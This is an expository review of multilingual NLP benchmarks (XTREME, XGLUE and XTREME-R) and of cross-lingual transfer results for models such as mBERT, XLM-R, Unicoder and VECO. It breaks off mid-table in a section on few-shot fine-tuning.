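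To test whether unfamiliar tag sequences were the problem, Hu and colleagues took every run of three part-of-speech tags in the development data of 25 languages and measured mBERT's accuracy separately on runs that did and did not occur in the English training data. In English, accuracy was 90.3% on the familiar runs and 63.0% on the unfamiliar ones. In the other languages, it averaged 50.6% and 12.1%. In Japanese, Chinese, Tamil, Telugu and Marathi, mBERT got none of the unfamiliar runs right.

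This may explain why more pretraining text helped reading comprehension more than tagging. To answer a question about a paragraph, a model mainly has to match the meaning of one text to another, and it seems to learn much of that from pretraining on ordinary text. But it learns which tag goes with a word's role from the labelled sentences, which were all in English. Tagging scores also correlated only weakly with the size of a language's Wikipedia, which fits this explanation.

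Unfamiliar tag sequences can't be the whole explanation, though. Even on sequences that appeared in the English training data, mBERT was 40 points less accurate in other languages than in English. The check covered only mBERT, so it doesn't directly show what limited XLM-R's accuracy.

For name recognition, Hu and colleagues compared names that appeared in the English training data with names that didn't. In French, mBERT's accuracy was 90.5% on the familiar names and 80.1% on the others. The drop was much larger in Swahili, from 96.3% to 66.6%, and in Indonesian, from 89.4% to 58.0%. But familiar names also tend to be short, and mBERT got 85.8% of all short names right in Indonesian, so length may account for most of the difference there. In Swahili it got only 65.7% of short names right, so it seems to have had trouble with names particular to that language.

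### What happens when the training data is in the target language

Some of the tasks have labelled training data in other languages, which Hu and colleagues used to find out how much of the gap came from training only in English.

| Training data for mBERT | Tagging (F1) | Name recognition (F1) | TyDi QA (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 70.3 | 62.2 | 59.7 |
| 1,000 examples in the target language | 87.6 | 77.9 | 58.7 |
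| All examples in the target language | 89.8 | 88.3 | 74.5 |
| All examples in all languages | 91.5 | 89.1 | 77.6 |

With the same model and pretraining, most of the gap between English and the other languages disappeared. For tagging, an appendix to the paper gives the starting point as 71.5% accuracy. In named entity recognition, the average of 88.3 was higher than the 85.2 mBERT had scored in English. On TyDi QA, the F1 gap between English and the other languages fell from almost 18 points to about 1, and Telugu rose from 49.6 to 80.2.

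XTREME mostly measures how much performance a model loses in other languages when it has labelled examples only in English. That loss matters a great deal to someone building a tool for a language without labelled data, but it doesn't measure how well mBERT can process Telugu. Ruder and colleagues, several of whom had worked on XTREME, say the remaining gap in its tasks is partly "an artefact of the evaluation setup".

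However, some of the improvement may have little to do with language. Different annotators tagged the text in each language, and a model trained on their sentences also learns their conventions. In name recognition, where a program labelled the text, the model can learn the program's labelling patterns, including its mistakes, and score higher for reproducing them.

For tagging, training on 1,000 sentences produced nearly 90% of the possible gain. On TyDi QA, training on 1,000 questions was not clearly better than training on English, since F1 was a point lower but exact match was almost 3 points higher (46.5 against 43.9). In their announcement of XTREME, Hu and colleagues misleadingly attribute the 88.3 in name recognition to a limited amount of data, when mBERT needed the full training sets to reach it.

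### Translating the training data or the test

When labelled data exists only in English, a developer can also use machine translation. Translate-train means translating the English training examples into the target language and fine-tuning a multilingual model on them. Translate-test means fine-tuning an English-only model on the original examples and translating each test item into English. Hu and colleagues tried both with Google's internal translation system.

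| Method | XNLI | PAWS-X | XQuAD | MLQA | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, English training | 65.4 | 81.9 | 64.5 | 61.4 | 59.7 |
| XLM-R, English training | 79.2 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 71.6 | 65.1 |
| mBERT, translate-train, one language at a time | 74.6 | 86.3 | 70.0 | 65.6 | 55.1 |
| mBERT, translate-train, all languages together | 75.1 | 88.9 | 72.4 | 67.6 | 64.2 |
| English BERT, translate-test | 74.3 | 84.4 | 76.3 | 71.9 | 72.1 |

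Three of these averages (both single-language XNLI figures for the translation methods, and translate-test on MLQA) come from the paper's scores for individual languages, which don't quite match its summary table. The difference matters most for translate-test on XNLI. The summary table gives an average of 76.5 and a gap to English of 6.7 points, while the individual scores give 74.3 and a gap of 12.4, which is larger than XLM-R's.

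Translating the training data closed much of the gap between mBERT and XLM-R, and put mBERT ahead on PAWS-X. But in a few cases scores fell sharply, such as on TyDi QA, where mBERT's F1 dropped from 49.3 to 31.9 in Bengali and from 49.6 to 27.4 in Telugu. Training on all the languages together recovered some of the loss. Reading tasks are hard to translate because the training data has to mark where each answer is, and the answer can get lost in translation. Hu and colleagues put markup tags around each answer before translating, and searched for the closest match if the tags disappeared. This recovered more than 97% of the answers, so lost answers alone are unlikely to explain the drops.

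Translate-test's apparent lead in reading may owe a lot to the way Hu and colleagues graded it. The lead was clearest on TyDi QA, where translate-test beat XLM-R by 7 points. The English BERT it used has about twice as many parameters as mBERT, and Hu and colleagues graded its answers in English, after discarding a few questions. A Hindi speaker would presumably want the answer in Hindi. In *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) ran a similar test on MLQA with a stronger English model and other translations, but mapped each answer back to the original text before grading it. Translate-test then averaged 61.8, compared with 72.7 for XLM-R without translation. In Hindi, it scored 42.7 against XLM-R's 71.6.

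Translate-train apparently helps on XNLI because the test items are translations too, and translated sentence pairs have quirks that a model can get used to. Artetxe and colleagues found that training in the language of the test isn't the main reason. When they fine-tuned XLM-R on training data machine-translated into Finnish, which isn't one of XNLI's languages, its average on the development set was 83.4%, against 81.0% with the original English data. On a new test that Spanish speakers wrote from scratch, training on translations into Spanish gave 81.3% and training on the English originals gave 81.0%, which is no real difference.

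The same idea improved translate-test. Artetxe and colleagues translated the English training data into Finnish and back, so that it resembled the translated text the English model would be tested on. The model's XNLI average rose from 77.7% to 82.3%. Better translation systems also helped. *Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification* (Artetxe, Goswami and colleagues, 2023) concluded that researchers had underrated translate-test and that the best method depends heavily on the task.

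A recent result suggests that English-only training can still be a poor choice for generative models. On *XHotpotQA* (2026), a test whose questions require combining several facts, Llama 3.1 8B got an F1 of 32.2 when prompted directly, 28.5 after training on English examples, and 53.4 after training on translated ones. This evidence is weak because the prediction files for the model trained on translated examples had gone missing, so nobody could recompute its score.

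### Whether the model makes the same mistakes in every language

XNLI has the same items in every language, so Hu and colleagues could check whether mBERT got the same ones right across languages. Of the items it answered correctly in English, it answered an average of 71.8% correctly in another language. Of those it got wrong in English, it answered about a third correctly in another language, the rate expected from guessing.

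Out of 100 items, mBERT gets about 81 right in English. In another language, it gets about 23 of those wrong and about 6 of the other 19 right. The 16.5-point gap is the net loss, so it understates how often the answer changes with the language. In other languages on XQuAD, mBERT found about 60% of the answers it had found in English and 20% of those it had missed.

### Language families and scripts

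mBERT transferred best to Germanic, Romance and Slavic languages, and poorly to the Niger-Congo languages and Thai. Hu and colleagues found XLM-R weakest in Chinese, Japanese, Korean and the Niger-Congo languages. How much the languages differ depends on the task. Outside English, XLM-R's XNLI scores range only from 71.2% in Swahili to 83.7% in Spanish, so a researcher who used XNLI alone would have thought the model fairly even. In name recognition they range from 1.3 in Thai to 84.0 in Dutch.

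The Thai figure probably reflects a problem with the data, since all four multilingual models scored below 4 in Thai name recognition, yet XLM-R got 77.4% on Thai XNLI. The low Japanese and Chinese scores are harder to explain this way. XLM-R scored 23.2 in Japanese and 33.1 in Chinese, both lower than mBERT's scores, although XLM-R was trained on a much larger corpus. Hu and colleagues suspect the tokeniser, whose vocabulary is shared by 100 languages and may hold too few Chinese characters.

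Hu and colleagues also concluded that models have difficulty with scripts other than the Latin alphabet. In their announcement, they cite mBERT's tagging accuracy of 86.9% in Spanish and 49.2% in Japanese. But mBERT scored 85.5% in Russian and 85.0% in Bulgarian, which use Cyrillic, and only 53.2% in Vietnamese and 55.7% in Yoruba, which use Latin letters, so script explains at most part of the difference. The grouping by script is also a little unreliable, because the paper's table of languages lists Yoruba under Arabic script and Tagalog under the scripts of India.

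### The machine-translated diagnostic sets

Only named entity recognition covers all forty languages. To compare more languages on harder tasks, Hu and colleagues machine-translated the English items of XNLI and XQuAD into the rest of the forty. These translations don't count towards the XTREME score, and in the benchmark's code repository Google calls them "noisy" and tells users not to treat them as ground truth.

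To check how far they could trust the extra sets, Hu and colleagues also machine-translated the tests into languages that already had professional translations and compared mBERT's scores on the two versions. On XNLI, mBERT scored 66.7% on the machine translations and 64.3% on the professional ones, and the difference reached 7 points in Urdu. On XQuAD, its F1 score was about 3 points lower on the machine translations, while its exact match score was almost the same.

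XTREME warns that machine-translated test sets overstate the performance of models trained on translations. The translate-train model scored 4 F1 points higher on the machine-translated XQuAD than on the professional translation. This difference comes entirely from Thai, where the model scored 36.9 on the professional translation and 79.5 on the machine translation, perhaps because the two versions put spaces in different places. Without Thai, exact match is still about 3 points higher on the machine translation.

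The check could only cover languages with professional translations, but the extra sets are meant for languages without them. Machine translation into Yoruba or Burmese was probably worse than into German or Spanish, so a low score on the Yoruba or Burmese set could result from a bad translation as easily as from a weak model.

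## XGLUE: search, advertising and text generation, April 2020

About ten days after XTREME came out, Liang, Duan and colleagues at Microsoft (2020) published *XGLUE*, a second benchmark in which models are trained in English and tested in other languages. It has eleven tasks and covers 19 languages. Four of the tasks, XNLI, PAWS-X, MLQA and part-of-speech tagging, are also in XTREME. A fifth, name recognition, uses an older dataset in four languages. The other six were new and came from Microsoft's Bing search engine and MSN news site. Two of these six require the model to write text, which no task in XTREME does.

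| New task | What the model does | Languages besides English |
|---|---|---|
| News classification | Put an article into one of ten categories | German, French, Spanish, Russian |
| Query-ad matching | Judge whether an advertisement suits a search query | German, French |
| Web page ranking | Rate a page's relevance to a query from 0 to 4 | German, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Chinese |
| Question-passage matching | Judge whether a passage answers a question | German, French |
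| Question generation | Write a question that a passage answers | German, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese |
| News title generation | Write a headline for an article | German, French, Spanish, Russian |

The new tasks each cover three to seven languages, including English, and eight in total. Chinese is the only one of the eight from outside Europe, and only web page ranking includes it. The other eleven languages in XGLUE appear only in the older tasks. Swahili, for example, is only in XNLI, and Polish is only in part-of-speech tagging. XGLUE therefore doesn't test whether a model can match advertisements to queries in Hindi or Arabic.

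For the Bing tasks, three workers labelled each item, and Liang and colleagues kept the items on which at least two agreed. The two matching tasks have only two possible labels, so at least two workers always agreed, and this rule can't have removed any doubtful items. For question generation, an in-house program selected the Spanish, Italian and Portuguese question-passage pairs without human labelling, with an accuracy of a little over 80%.

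### Results on the understanding tasks

Liang and colleagues tested mBERT, the smaller "base" version of XLM-R, and their own model, Unicoder. The last column below is calculated from their scores for individual languages.

| Task | mBERT | XLM-R base | Unicoder | Gap to English, XLM-R base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name recognition | 78.2 | 79.0 | 79.7 | 15.9 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 74.7 | 79.8 | 79.6 | 17.3 |
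| MLQA | 60.7 | 65.1 | 66.0 | 17.5 |
| XNLI | 66.3 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 11.2 |
| PAWS-X | 87.2 | 89.5 | 90.1 | 6.5 |
| News classification | 82.7 | 83.4 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| Query-ad matching | 64.2 | 68.6 | 68.4 | 4.7 |
| Web page ranking | 73.5 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 4.9 |
| Question-passage matching | 66.1 | 68.4 | 68.9 | 1.4 |
| Average | 72.6 | 75.8 | 76.2 | |

The older tasks again show a gap between English and other languages. On XNLI, XLM-R base scored 84.6% in English, 64.7% in Swahili and 65.1% in Urdu. Its margin over guessing in Swahili was about 61% of its margin in English, compared with 35% for mBERT. In tagging, mBERT scored 95.6% in English and 91.3% in Italian but only 43.3% in Thai. XLM-R base scored about 15 points higher than mBERT in Thai and Arabic and 16 points higher in Hindi, but less than a point higher in Vietnamese.

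The gaps on the three search tasks are small partly because of the choice of languages. On XNLI, XLM-R base's gap falls from 11.2 points to 7.0 if one counts only German and French. The models also weren't very good at the matching tasks in English, so they had less accuracy to lose in other languages. XLM-R base judged 69.3% of English question-passage pairs correctly, and guessing would get 50% if the two labels are equally common.

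Web page ranking uses a different measure, normalised discounted cumulative gain, which compares the model's ordering of the pages with the best possible ordering and gives most weight to the top of the list. Even a random ordering scores well above zero, so differences between models tend to look small. Scores still varied by language, with XLM-R base reaching 78.2 in English and 63.9 in Chinese.

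News classification has a larger gap, although all its languages are European. XLM-R base did slightly worse in French (78.2%) than in Russian (79.4%), even though French is closer to English. The articles differ from language to language, so the French ones may be harder to classify.

Unicoder's average score is 0.4 points higher than XLM-R base's, a lead too small to mean much. In *Unicoder*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2019) built the original model by giving XLM extra training on translated sentences, for example by having it decide whether two sentences in different languages meant the same. For XGLUE, Liang and colleagues used a simpler method. They continued training XLM-R base to predict hidden words in ordinary text and in pairs of translated sentences.

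Ji, Mickus and colleagues (2024), in *Can Machine Translation Bridge Multilingual Pretraining and Cross-lingual Transfer Learning?*, later reran eight of the nine tasks, all but MLQA. XLM-R base again beat mBERT on all eight, though its averages differed from the original ones by up to 1.7 points. They also found that further training a multilingual model to translate usually made it worse at these tasks. Such training differs from predicting hidden words in translated pairs, but the result is another reason not to assume that translated text helps.

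Liang and colleagues also selected their models less strictly than Hu and colleagues. They chose the version of each model that did best on practice items in all the languages, whereas Hu and colleagues used only English practice items and encouraged others to do the same. Liang and colleagues trained their models only on English examples, but labelled data in the other languages still influenced which version they chose.

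### How BLEU scores a headline

XGLUE scores both writing tasks with BLEU, which researchers designed for machine translation. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, explain how it compares a program's output with a reference text written by a person:

1. Find the share of words in the output that also occur in the reference, crediting each word no more often than the reference uses it.
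2. Do the same for runs of two, three and four words. This gives four shares, *p₁* to *p₄*, each pooled over the whole test set.
3. Take their geometric mean, *(p₁p₂p₃p₄)^(1/4)*.
4. If the output is shorter than the reference, multiply by *exp(1 − r/c)*, where *r* is the length of the reference and *c* the length of the output.

Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. Suppose the real headline is "Storm closes schools and roads in northern Spain" and the model writes "Storm closes schools and shops in northern Spain". The shares are 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 1/5, so one wrong word lowers the score from 100 to 50. "Bad weather shuts Spanish schools" would also be a good headline, but it shares only one word with the reference and no sequence of two or more words. Headlines therefore score low even when they are decent.

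### Why XLM-R failed at writing in other languages

| Model | English | Spanish | French | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 9.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| XLM-R base | 8.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Unicoder, restoring damaged text | 15.6 | 9.0 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 7.7 |
| Unicoder, predicting two tokens ahead | 15.8 | 11.9 | 9.9 | 7.5 | 8.4 |

After training on English news titles only, XLM-R base scored 8.1 BLEU when generating titles in English and at most 0.6 in any other language. On question generation it scored 6.0 in English and at most 0.1 elsewhere. The same model lost only about 10 points outside English when it classified news articles, so it could evidently understand something of a Spanish article even though it could not write a Spanish headline.

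XLM-R is only an encoder, so Liang and colleagues had to attach a decoder, the component that produces text token by token. They trained the combined model directly on English titles. Because the decoder was never trained to write Spanish or Russian, near-zero scores in those languages are hardly surprising.

But training a model to generate text during pretraining doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Why Does Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation Fail?*, Li and Murray (2023) fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual model pretrained this way, on English how-to articles. Given Chinese and Korean articles, it produced relevant advice in English. They found that fine-tuning on English makes the model's vectors for a sentence and its translation more alike. This helps in classification, where both sentences should get the same label. But a Chinese summary needs different words from an English one, and a model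 that no longer distinguishes the two inputs well may write in the wrong language. Fine-tuning on two languages reduced this problem by 68%.

BLEU can't show whether XLM-R made the same mistake in XGLUE, because a sensible English headline for a Russian article scores about as badly as gibberish. Scores were similarly low in *MTG* (2021), another set of writing tasks, where XLM scored 0.02 in both German and French after training only on English.

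Liang and colleagues added the missing decoder training to Unicoder in two separate versions. In the first, they replaced stretches of text in 100 languages with a placeholder and trained the decoder to reproduce the original. In the second, they hid stretches of nine tokens and trained the decoder to predict the next two tokens at each step instead of one. The first version gives the more direct comparison because it started from XLM-R. Its score nearly doubled in English and rose from near zero to between 6.8 and 9.0 in the other languages.

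Question generation also improved, but unevenly. The second version scored 17.0 in Italian and 14.8 in Spanish, both above its 13.9 in English, but only 4.9 in French and 3.7 in German. This gap seems more likely to come from how the data was produced than from the languages themselves, since French is about as close to English as Italian is. People labelled the French and German data, while a program selected the Italian, Spanish and Portuguese pairs.

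### Is English the best language to train on?

To find out, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Unicoder on XNLI fifteen times, once in each language, and tested every version in all fifteen.

| Training language | Average | English | Swahili | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 75.3 | 85.4 | 67.4 | 66.3 |
| Spanish | 76.4 | 84.5 | 67.7 | 69.6 |
| Greek | 76.4 | 83.8 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| Turkish | 76.4 | 83.3 | 69.3 | 70.3 |
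| Swahili | 75.6 | 82.0 | 71.4 | 69.5 |
| Urdu | 71.5 | 76.7 | 66.0 | 67.5 |
| All fifteen | 79.4 | 85.8 | 73.2 | 72.4 |

Eleven of the fourteen other languages gave a higher average score than English when used for training. Training on Turkish reduced the gap to English from about 11 points to 7, partly because the English score dropped by 2 points.

Training on Turkish may have given better results than training on English because the Turkish examples are translations. XNLI has original training data only in English, and the Turkish examples were machine-translated from it. The test items outside English are also translations, so the models may have got used to translated text, as in Artetxe and colleagues' experiment with Finnish. The Swahili result fits this explanation, since XLM-R had far less Swahili text than English to learn from, yet training on Swahili examples gave a slightly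 better average. The differences among the leading languages are also small enough to be noise, so the results don't show that Turkish is a better starting point than English.

Urdu is the exception. A model trained on Urdu examples did worse on the Urdu test (67.5%) than one trained on Turkish examples (70.3%). Poor translations of the training data into Urdu would explain this.

Training on all fifteen languages together worked best, with an average of 79.4%. The English score barely changed, while Swahili gained almost 6 points and Urdu 6. Huang and colleagues had seen a similar gain with the original Unicoder. The extra examples are only translations of the English ones, so this is a form of translate-train.

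### Russian headlines and the limits of BLEU

The MSN site had real headlines in all five languages, so Liang and colleagues could repeat the experiment on title generation without translating anything. After training on all five, the first version of Unicoder scored 33.4 in Russian and 18.5 in English, and the second scored 15.8 and 15.6. Taken at face value, these scores would make the first version nearly twice as good at writing Russian headlines as English ones (a relative score of 181%) and the second about equally good at both.

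BLEU doesn't support either conclusion. *It's Easier to Translate out of English than into it* (Bugliarello, Mielke and colleagues, 2020) points out that languages need different numbers of words to express the same thing. "I will have been programming" is five words in English and could be a single word in a language with enough endings. An English output can earn credit for getting part of the phrase right, but the single word earns credit only if all of it is right. Scores also depend on how the tester splits the text, as *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (2018) shows by scoring the same translations in several ways.

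Bugliarello and colleagues tested how much this matters by training translation systems on the same sentences in 21 European languages. The average BLEU score suggests that translating into English is easier, at 43.5 against 38.7 for translating out of it. But when they measured how much information the original sentence gives a model for predicting the translation, the systems did better out of English, with 102.1 bits against 96.9.

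Russian has more word endings than English, so the word-count argument alone would predict lower scores in Russian. Something else must have raised the Russian score of 33.4. For example, Russian headlines on MSN may repeat more of the article's wording. The word-count argument also doesn't explain why the first version's Russian score doubled from the 16.6 it got after training on Russian alone, while the second version's didn't improve. Liang and colleagues don't discuss this. The BLEU scores can show that Unicoder writes better German headlines than XLM-R, because both models were tested on the same German data, but not how far Unicoder's German is behind its English.

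### How XGLUE and XTREME differ

Hu and colleagues chose varied languages for XTREME to test how widely transfer works, while Liang and colleagues based XGLUE on tasks a search company needs to do. Thirteen of XGLUE's 19 languages are Indo-European, compared with 16 of XTREME's 40, and XTREME includes all of XGLUE's languages except Polish. XGLUE is therefore a weaker test of transfer across varied languages, but it includes text generation and uses real queries and advertisements. In its XGLUE announcement, Microsoft describes the new tasks as much of what commercial search engines do.

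Microsoft encouraged people working on XTREME to submit their models to XGLUE as well, but few did. The leaderboard lists two systems for understanding and four for generation, the latest from January 2022. The better of the two understanding systems, from *FILTER* (2020), also led XTREME at the time. It had about twice as many parameters as Unicoder and used translated training data. On the five older understanding tasks it averaged 83.6, about 5.5 points more than Unicoder, but on the four new ones its lead was only 2.1 points, with no gain on news classification. Progress on the standard academic tests may have been less useful for a search engine than it appeared, or the labels in the new tasks may be too unreliable for any model to score much higher. The second explanation is hard to rule out because XGLUE has no estimates of human performance.

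## 2020 to 2023: rapid gains on XTREME and its two successors

XTREME attracted far more entries than XGLUE, and its scores rose fast. By April 2021, thirteen months after the benchmark came out, the average score had risen from 55.8 to 81.4, according to Ruder and colleagues. The first figure is close to the score of XLM, the weakest original baseline. XLM-R, another of those baselines, had already scored 68.1, so a year of new work added about 13 points.

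The gain was uneven. The table below groups the nine tasks into four categories, as Google Research's leaderboard does. *VECO* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares VECO, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with XLM-R task by task. The VECO 2.0 column comes from the leaderboard, where that model took first place in March 2023.

| Category | XLM-R | VECO | VECO 2.0 | Human estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
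| Sentence pairs (XNLI, PAWS-X) | 82.8 | 88.6 | 90.8 | 95.1 |
| Labelling words (tagging, names) | 69.0 | 75.4 | 84.6 | 97.0 |
| Reading (XQuAD, MLQA, TyDi QA) | 62.1 | 72.5 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| Retrieval (BUCC, Tatoeba) | 61.7 | 91.9 | 94.9 | none |
| Average of the nine tasks | 68.1 | 81.0 | 85.8 | 93.3 |

Two of the nine tasks are retrieval tasks, and they account for just over half of VECO's gain over XLM-R. Ruder and colleagues report a 45-point rise in retrieval, from 47.7 to 92.7, but they measure from mBERT rather than XLM-R. They also say that reading and word labelling improved "only slightly", which is fair compared with retrieval, but VECO gained 10 points in reading and 6 in labelling. More than half of the reading gain came from TyDi QA, where XLM-R's original average included the suspiciously low Korean score.

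### What translated sentences added

VECO and several of its rivals learned from parallel text (sentences paired with their translations). XLM had too, but Luo and colleagues noticed that it made little use of the translations. When XLM processed "Take a seat and have a rest" alongside the Chinese version, the English words drew almost entirely on other English words. Luo's team therefore added a component to every layer of VECO that draws on the other sentence. The model has to predict hidden words twice, once from their own sentence alone and once with the translation as well.

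Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *ERNIE-M*, a model from Baidu, went further and made the model predict some hidden words from the translation alone. They also wanted it to learn from ordinary text, since most languages have few translated sentences. For this they used two steps:

1. Give the model a sentence that has no translation and let it guess some words of one.
2. Attach the guesses to the sentence, hide some of the original words, and train the model to restore them using both.

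These methods improved retrieval much more than any other task. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned VECO on English examples only, it beat XLM-R by 19 points on BUCC and 18 on Tatoeba, but by only 0.7 on XNLI and 0.1 F1 on MLQA. Ouyang and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by continuing to train the smaller version of XLM-R in several ways for the same number of steps. Training on more ordinary text raised its XNLI average only from 75.7% to 75.8%, while parallel text and the new methods together raised it to 76.9%. The same combination raised F1 on name recognition in four languages from 79.2 to 79.6.

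The likely reason is that learning to fill in hidden words doesn't require a model to give a sentence and its translation similar vectors, which retrieval needs. Training on translation pairs is close to training for the test itself. When Ouyang and colleagues later trained ERNIE-M to pick out translations, its Tatoeba accuracy rose from 87.9% to 93.3%.

But XLM-R's first scores understated the quality of its vectors. Hu and colleagues took the vectors from the model before any fine-tuning and got 57.3% on Tatoeba. Ruder and colleagues later fine-tuned XLM-R on English reading comprehension questions first and got 77.3%, on a slightly larger set of languages. Around 20 points of the apparent progress on this task therefore required no translated text.

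The smaller version of ERNIE-M had a gap to English of 8.8 points on XNLI, against 10.3 for XLM-R, and of 15.0 points on MLQA, against 15.6. (The ERNIE-M paper prints 17.6 for XLM-R on MLQA, but its scores by language give 15.6.) Even these modest reductions may overstate the method's benefit. The parallel text that Ouyang and colleagues list covers exactly the fourteen languages that XNLI tests besides English, which include all of MLQA's, so neither test measures how well the method works in a language without translations.

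### What translated training examples added

The other large contribution came from machine-translating the English fine-tuning examples. On XNLI, this cut the gap from 8.8 points to 5.9 for the larger XLM-R and from 7.9 to 5.7 for the larger ERNIE-M. With translated examples, ERNIE-M's special pretraining hardly affected the gap. Some of the benefit probably comes from adapting the model to translated text, as Artetxe and colleagues had found.

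Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned XLM-R on translated examples, which raised its XTREME average from 68.1 to 74.4. VECO reached 77.2 with the same fine-tuning, and 81.0 when it received each example together with its translation. So about half of VECO's 13-point lead over the original XLM-R comes from fine-tuning on translated examples. Translation changes the word order, so the labels for tagging and name recognition no longer line up with the words. Luo and colleagues therefore used a model trained on English to label the translated sentences.

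The leaderboard ranked all such systems together, whatever data they had used. Its average originally measured how well a skill learned in English transfers to other languages, but by 2021 the top scores also reflected the quality of the developers' translation systems and the amount of parallel text they had collected.

Companies kept competing for first place. Microsoft announced in October 2020 that its T-ULRv2 had beaten an earlier VECO entry by 3.5 points. In September 2021 Microsoft returned to the top with T-ULRv5, which had 2.2 billion parameters and led in all four categories. Its successor scored 85.5 in 2022 and also took first place on GLUE, an English-only benchmark. Microsoft presented this as progress against the "curse of multilinguality", in which a model of fixed size tends to do worse in each language as it covers more languages.

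Overall progress had slowed by then, with the best score rising only 4.4 points between April 2021 and March 2023. The human performance figure excludes the retrieval tasks. Without them, VECO 2.0 averages 84.2, which is 9 points below human performance. Its overall score, which includes them, is 7.5 points below.

### XTREME-R: harder tasks and fifty languages

Ruder and colleagues introduced XTREME-R to direct attention to tasks that were still hard for models. They dropped PAWS-X and BUCC, which covered few languages and left little room for improvement, and added three tasks for a total of ten. They also added ten languages, including Wolof, Haitian Creole and Cusco Quechua. The resulting fifty languages are no more diverse than XTREME's forty on the paper's two diversity indices, and slightly less diverse in language families, but they include languages with much less text. The Wolof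 Wikipedia had about 2,000 articles, compared with 30,000 in the Yoruba Wikipedia, the smallest for any XTREME language.

One new task, XCOPA, tests common sense about cause and effect. After "The glass fell off the table", for instance, a model should prefer "It broke" to "It filled up". Translators put the English items into eleven languages. XLM-R scored 80.6% in Indonesian but only 52.8% in Quechua and 52.6% in Haitian Creole, where guessing would score about 50%. The best English model of the time scored 94.8% on the original English test.

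The baselines include mT5, which has 13 billion parameters, more than twenty times as many as XLM-R. All three models learned the tasks from English examples.

| Task | Measure | mBERT | XLM-R Large | mT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | Accuracy | 66.5 | 79.2 | 84.8 |
| XCOPA (new) | Accuracy | 56.1 | 69.2 | 74.9 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | F1 | 70.9 | 75.0 | 71.5 |
| Name recognition | F1 | 62.7 | 64.4 | 68.8 |
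| XQuAD | F1 | 65.1 | 77.2 | 81.5 |
| MLQA | F1 | 61.3 | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| TyDi QA | F1 | 58.4 | 64.3 | 80.1 |
| Tatoeba | Accuracy | 43.3 | 77.3 | 45.7 |
| LAReQA (new) | Average precision | 21.6 | 40.7 | 24.7 |
| Mewsli-X (new) | Average precision | 38.6 | 45.7 | 41.7 |
| Average | | 54.1 | 65.3 | 64.6 |

(The printed averages don't quite match the task scores. Averaging them as XTREME does gives 52.1, 63.9 and 62.6.)

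mT5 won six of the ten tasks and still came second overall. Its weak spot was retrieval, and on the two new retrieval tasks Ruder and colleagues didn't have the computing power to fine-tune it as they had the others. On the seven remaining tasks it averages 73.3 against XLM-R's 68.0. Someone choosing a model for anything except retrieval would have been misled by the ranking.

The scores by language give these gaps to English on seven of the tasks, with F1 for the reading tests:

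| Task | Gap, mBERT | Gap, XLM-R Large |
|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 16.3 | 10.1 |
| Name recognition | 22.3 | 20.6 |
| XQuAD | 21.4 | 11.2 |
| MLQA | 22.6 | 13.1 |
| TyDi QA | 12.4 | 5.5 |
| LAReQA | 10.7 | 6.0 |
| Mewsli-X | 17.8 | 15.4 |

The much larger mT5 had a gap of 8.3 points on XNLI and 9.5 on XQuAD, so scale was narrowing the gap, but slowly.

### Searching a pool of many languages

In Tatoeba, all the candidates are in English, so a model can do well even if it keeps each language's vectors in a separate region, as long as the arrangement inside each region is similar. The two new retrieval tasks remove this advantage by mixing languages among the candidates. In LAReQA, a question has eleven correct answers, one per language, among 13,014 candidate sentences, and the model should rank all eleven above every wrong answer. A model that separates languages will rank wrong answers in the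 question's own language above correct answers in other languages.

XLM-R was much better at retrieving answers in the language of the question. Its average precision was 57.1 when the only correct answer was in that language and 28.7 when it was in another. mBERT scored 58.2 and 12.1. XLM-R's 28.4-point drop is far larger than its 6-point gap between English and other languages on the same task, so a model can perform fairly evenly across languages and still be bad at matching questions to answers in another language.

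Mewsli-X tests whether a model can match a name in a news article to the right description among a million in fifty languages. XLM-R scored 64.8 for names in German articles, 30.8 in Romanian and 14.9 in Tamil. Differences in the test items may explain much of this gap. XLM-R averaged 83.6 when the article and the description were in the same language and 35.5 when they weren't. About a third of the names in German articles have their description in German, while the same-language share is only 7% for Romanian and 4% for Tamil.

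### Tests built from templates

XTREME-R also came with a diagnostic suite called MultiCheckList. Translators translated short templates and word lists into 49 languages, and a program combined them into questions. For example, one template produces "Ben is smaller than Frank. Who is less small?" Translating about 550 words per language cost $4,360 in total, far less than creating a new test set in each language would.

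Ruder and colleagues ran six such tests on XLM-R after fine-tuning it on English reading comprehension questions. The model failed 24% of the time in English, 82% in Chinese, 83% in Swahili and 100% in Wolof. The failures in Wolof and other languages with little or no training text are plausible, but the Chinese figure is surprising for a model that scores 78% on Chinese XNLI.

All the items in a test share a few sentence patterns, so one awkward pattern can ruin the whole score. On comparisons like the one about Ben and Frank, XLM-R's error rate was 0% in Georgian and 100% in Turkish. The designers admit that some translations sound stilted, and compare one Japanese question to "Who is more not calm?" Other errors are near misses, as when XLM-R was asked in Afrikaans what material a candle was made of and answered "blue and iron" instead of "iron". The suite is useful for finding failures,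 but its error rates are not a good measure of the gap between English and other languages.

### What a few labelled examples are worth

Ruder and colleagues kept XTREME's rule of fine-tuning only in English because they thought it best showed how much a model had learned about other languages in pretraining. Lauscher, Ravishankar and colleagues had already questioned whether this setup was sensible to study in *From Zero to Hero* (2020). They fine-tuned mBERT and the smaller XLM-R on English, then on a handful of examples in the target language. The figures below are mBERT's averages over the non-English languages. Parsing here means finding which word each word depends on, as "letter" depends on "read" in "John read a letter".

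| Task | English only | +10 examples | +100 | +1,000 | Estimated cost of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
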